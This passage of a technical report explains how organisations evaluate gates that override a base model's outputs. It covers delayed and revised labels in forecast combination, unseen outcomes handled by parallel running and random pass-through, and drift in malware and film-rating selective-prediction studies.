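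The experiments are weaker evidence than the proof. In a comparison of 20 language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 both answered about 60.5% of the answerable questions correctly, but their UtilityAUC scores were 0.82 and 0.75. However, half of the 15,000 questions called for a refusal, and Gemini correctly refused 90% of those, compared with 82% for MiMo. The main comparison also used only whether each model answered, with no finer confidence score, so it provides little evidence of how well the models rank their errors.

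A good area does not guarantee good results at the threshold an organisation uses. *Not Just How Much, But Where* reports a case where the ranking by area differed from the ranking at 80% coverage. The area is useful for comparing candidate scores during development, but the decision to deploy should be based on fixes and breaks at the chosen threshold.

### Labels that arrive late

After deployment, the correct answers often take time to arrive. If the hospital confirms diagnoses after 30 days and processes 2,000 images a day, it will have used 60,000 outputs before it can check the first. In the meantime, it can watch the switch rate and how often the radiologist disagrees with the base model. A sudden change in either is a reason to investigate, but neither rate shows whether the override is still helping.

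Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, studied this problem with frozen forecasters. They first showed that a single correction can be unreliable. With the same type of base model, a corrector fitted on held-out data reduced squared error by 7.5% on ETTm2, a series of electricity transformer measurements, but increased it by 5.2% on a weather series.

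Their gate therefore blends three forecasts: the frozen one, one from a static corrector trained once, and one from an online corrector that keeps learning. This is a weighted average rather than a strict override, although nearly all the weight can go to one forecast. Each forecast covers the next 96 time steps, so the system stores it until all 96 outcomes are known, then calculates its loss ℓ and multiplies its weight by exp(−0.1ℓ). It then rescales the weights to sum to one. If the frozen, static and online forecasts start with equal weights and have losses of 1.0, 0.9 and 1.6 at every update, their weights after 50 updates are about 37%, 61% and 2%.

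No losses arrive during the first 96 steps, so a bad starting weight can have a lasting effect on error. On exchange-rate data, the online corrector alone increased the error of one base model by 65%. A gate that started with equal weight on the corrector and the frozen forecast ended with 5.8% more error than the frozen forecast alone. Kim and colleagues solved this by first running the same updates on held-out data, which removed almost all the weight from the online corrector before the test began. The table gives the change in squared error for four of their 28 combinations of data and base model.

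| Data, base model | Static corrector | Online corrector | Held-out corrector | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm2, DLinear | −0.9% | −7.6% | −7.5% | −7.5% |
| Weather, DLinear | −4.9% | +0.4% | +5.2% | −4.8% |
| Exchange rates, PatchTST | −7.4% | +65.2% | +85.1% | −7.1% |
| ETTh2, PatchTST | −0.2% | +0.9% | +1.2% | +0.03% |

Across all 28 combinations, the gate reduced the error by 4.0% on average and increased it by 0.15% at worst. The static corrector alone never increased the error, but reduced it by only 2.2% on average. On these benchmarks, an organisation that mainly wanted to avoid increasing the error could have used the static corrector without the gate.

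The gate had a clearer advantage on published electricity demand forecasts for seven European zones. It reduced the average error in every zone, by 0.1% to 57%. The held-out corrector roughly doubled the error in Denmark, where the original forecast was already very accurate, and the static corrector slightly increased the error in three zones.

These limits on harm were measured and are not guaranteed. The theory bounds the gate's total loss relative to the best single forecast over a long period, so the gate can still do badly over a short one. On one series with too little held-out data to fit the online corrector, the gate put most of its weight on that corrector in four of five runs and finished 23% worse than the frozen forecast on average. The method also failed when Kim and colleagues added a corrector that changed quickly, because the gate weighted it by an earlier version's performance.

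Early labels may also be wrong. Grid operators publish provisional demand figures within an hour and settled ones up to three months later. When the system learned from provisional figures but Kim and colleagues scored it on settled ones, only four of the seven zones improved. Italy went from a 10.1% reduction in error to a 6.2% increase. If every forecast is too low by about the same amount, so is any weighted average of them. Learning from the settled figures restored the gains in all seven zones, even with a 30-day delay. A hospital that trains its gate on first readings and judges it by final diagnoses could have the same problem.

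### Outcomes that nobody sees

Kim and colleagues could score every forecast because a forecast barely affects how much electricity people use. Other outputs determine what happens next, so an override can prevent anyone from observing the result of the output it replaced. If an override blocks a card payment that the base model would have approved, the bank may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* has a similar gap because it estimated the benefit of handing tasks to another agent by joining records of separate runs. Those records do not show what happens when the second agent takes over after the first has already changed something on a website.

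One remedy is silent parallel running, in which both systems process the same inputs but only one affects the outcome. Before deployment, the gate and the replacement can run in the background while the base model's outputs remain in use. After deployment, the base model's output is available for every input without extra work, but the replacement normally runs only when the gate fires. Finding other inputs where an override would have helped requires the replacement's answers on those inputs too. If the hospital overrides 300 of its 2,000 daily images, having a radiologist read the other 1,700 at three minutes each would take 85 hours a day. Reading a random 2% of them would take under two hours and would also reveal errors that the gate misses.

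Parallel running works when the correct answer eventually becomes known whatever the system does, as with most diagnoses. It cannot show whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, so a bank can use random pass-through, which lets the base model's output stand in a small random share of the cases where the gate fires. Suppose the override would block 10,000 payments a month that the base model would have approved, and the bank lets a random 2% of them through. If 60 of those 200 payments turn out to be fraudulent, the bank can estimate that about 30% of the payments it blocks are fraudulent, give or take 6 points, and that the other 70% are breaks, or legitimate payments that the override wrongly blocked.

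To get this estimate, the bank lets through 60 frauds a month that the override would have stopped. The bank could limit pass-through to small payments, but the estimate would then cover only those. In medicine, deliberately leaving a suspected error in place is often unacceptable, so random pass-through suits only decisions where a mistake does little harm or is easy to reverse.

### When the error regions move

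A gate learns which inputs the base model got wrong in the past. When the inputs change, it may keep overriding outputs that are now reliable, as the patched networks did when flipped digits returned to normal. It may also let new errors through because it estimates their risk as low.

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, followed Android malware classifiers through 30 months of new apps. The classifiers received newly labelled apps every month, and the gate's threshold was reset each month using scores from the previous six months. Every classifier's F1 still fell over time on the main dataset. The classifier with the highest F1 never had the most reliable ranking of its errors. For one method, errors were concentrated among apps that looked typical, although the method was designed on the assumption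 that errors would lie far from typical examples of each class.

For most of the classifiers, withholding the least confident outputs lowered F1 on the rest. F1 here depends on how well a classifier finds malware, so it can fall without the error rate rising if the gate mainly withholds correct malware detections. The decline over time was mild on one of the three other datasets and absent on two.

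In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) distinguishes two reasons for uncertainty. A system may have too little data about a case, such as a new user of a film website, or the world may have changed since the system was trained. Doku proves that raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy on the remaining cases if and only if no band of confidence scores is more accurate than all the cases above it taken together. A builder can check for such bands on held-out data by grouping cases by confidence and comparing their accuracy.

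The main experiment predicted film ratings and used the number of past ratings as the confidence score. One test involved new users, and another used ratings made after those in the training data. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) after removing the least confident predictions.

| Test and confidence signal | None removed | 10% removed | 25% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users, number of ratings | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.012 |
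| Later ratings, number of ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
| Later ratings, how recent the data are | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
| Later ratings, predicted error | 1.027 | 1.022 | 1.016 |
| Later ratings, disagreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |
| Later ratings, random removal | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 |

The gate worked as intended with new users. With later ratings, removing more predictions eventually made the remaining ones worse, because the number of ratings somebody has given is a poor indicator of whether their taste has changed. Using disagreement among models to choose which predictions to remove worked much better. The gate also worked in tests on online shopping and hospital records, where Doku attributes most of the uncertainty to missing data. On the hospital records, accuracy rose from 35% on all cases to 86% on the 8% of cases with the highest confidence.

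Resetting the threshold on recent data did not solve the drift problem. A new threshold changes how many cases the gate flags but not how it ranks them, and the ranking was wrong. Doku reports that resetting raised the average error slightly, from 1.028 to 1.032. The whole difference comes from the first of four periods, when there were no recent data to use, and the results in the other three were practically the same.

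Doku also argues against training classifiers to find large errors. The AUROC of one such classifier fell from about 0.71 on its training data to between 0.61 and 0.62 on new data. The fall was about the same for new users and new films as for later ratings, and the study has no comparison without a shift, so some of the fall may come from testing on new data. In the table, a model trained to predict large errors gave better results on later ratings than the number of past ratings did, which also counts against the argument. The evidence of failure under drift comes mainly from this one film dataset, and Doku did not test a gate in live use. The experiments measure only the predictions that remain, so they do not show whether a replacement would have done better on those removed.

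An organisation can watch for drift by repeating the count of fixes and breaks on each month's newly labelled cases, including the random samples. It should decide beforehand what result would make it retrain the gate or switch it off. If it tested at the 5% level every month, it would have up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the override's performance had not changed. A stricter level would reduce false alarms, but the organisation would take longer to notice a real decline.
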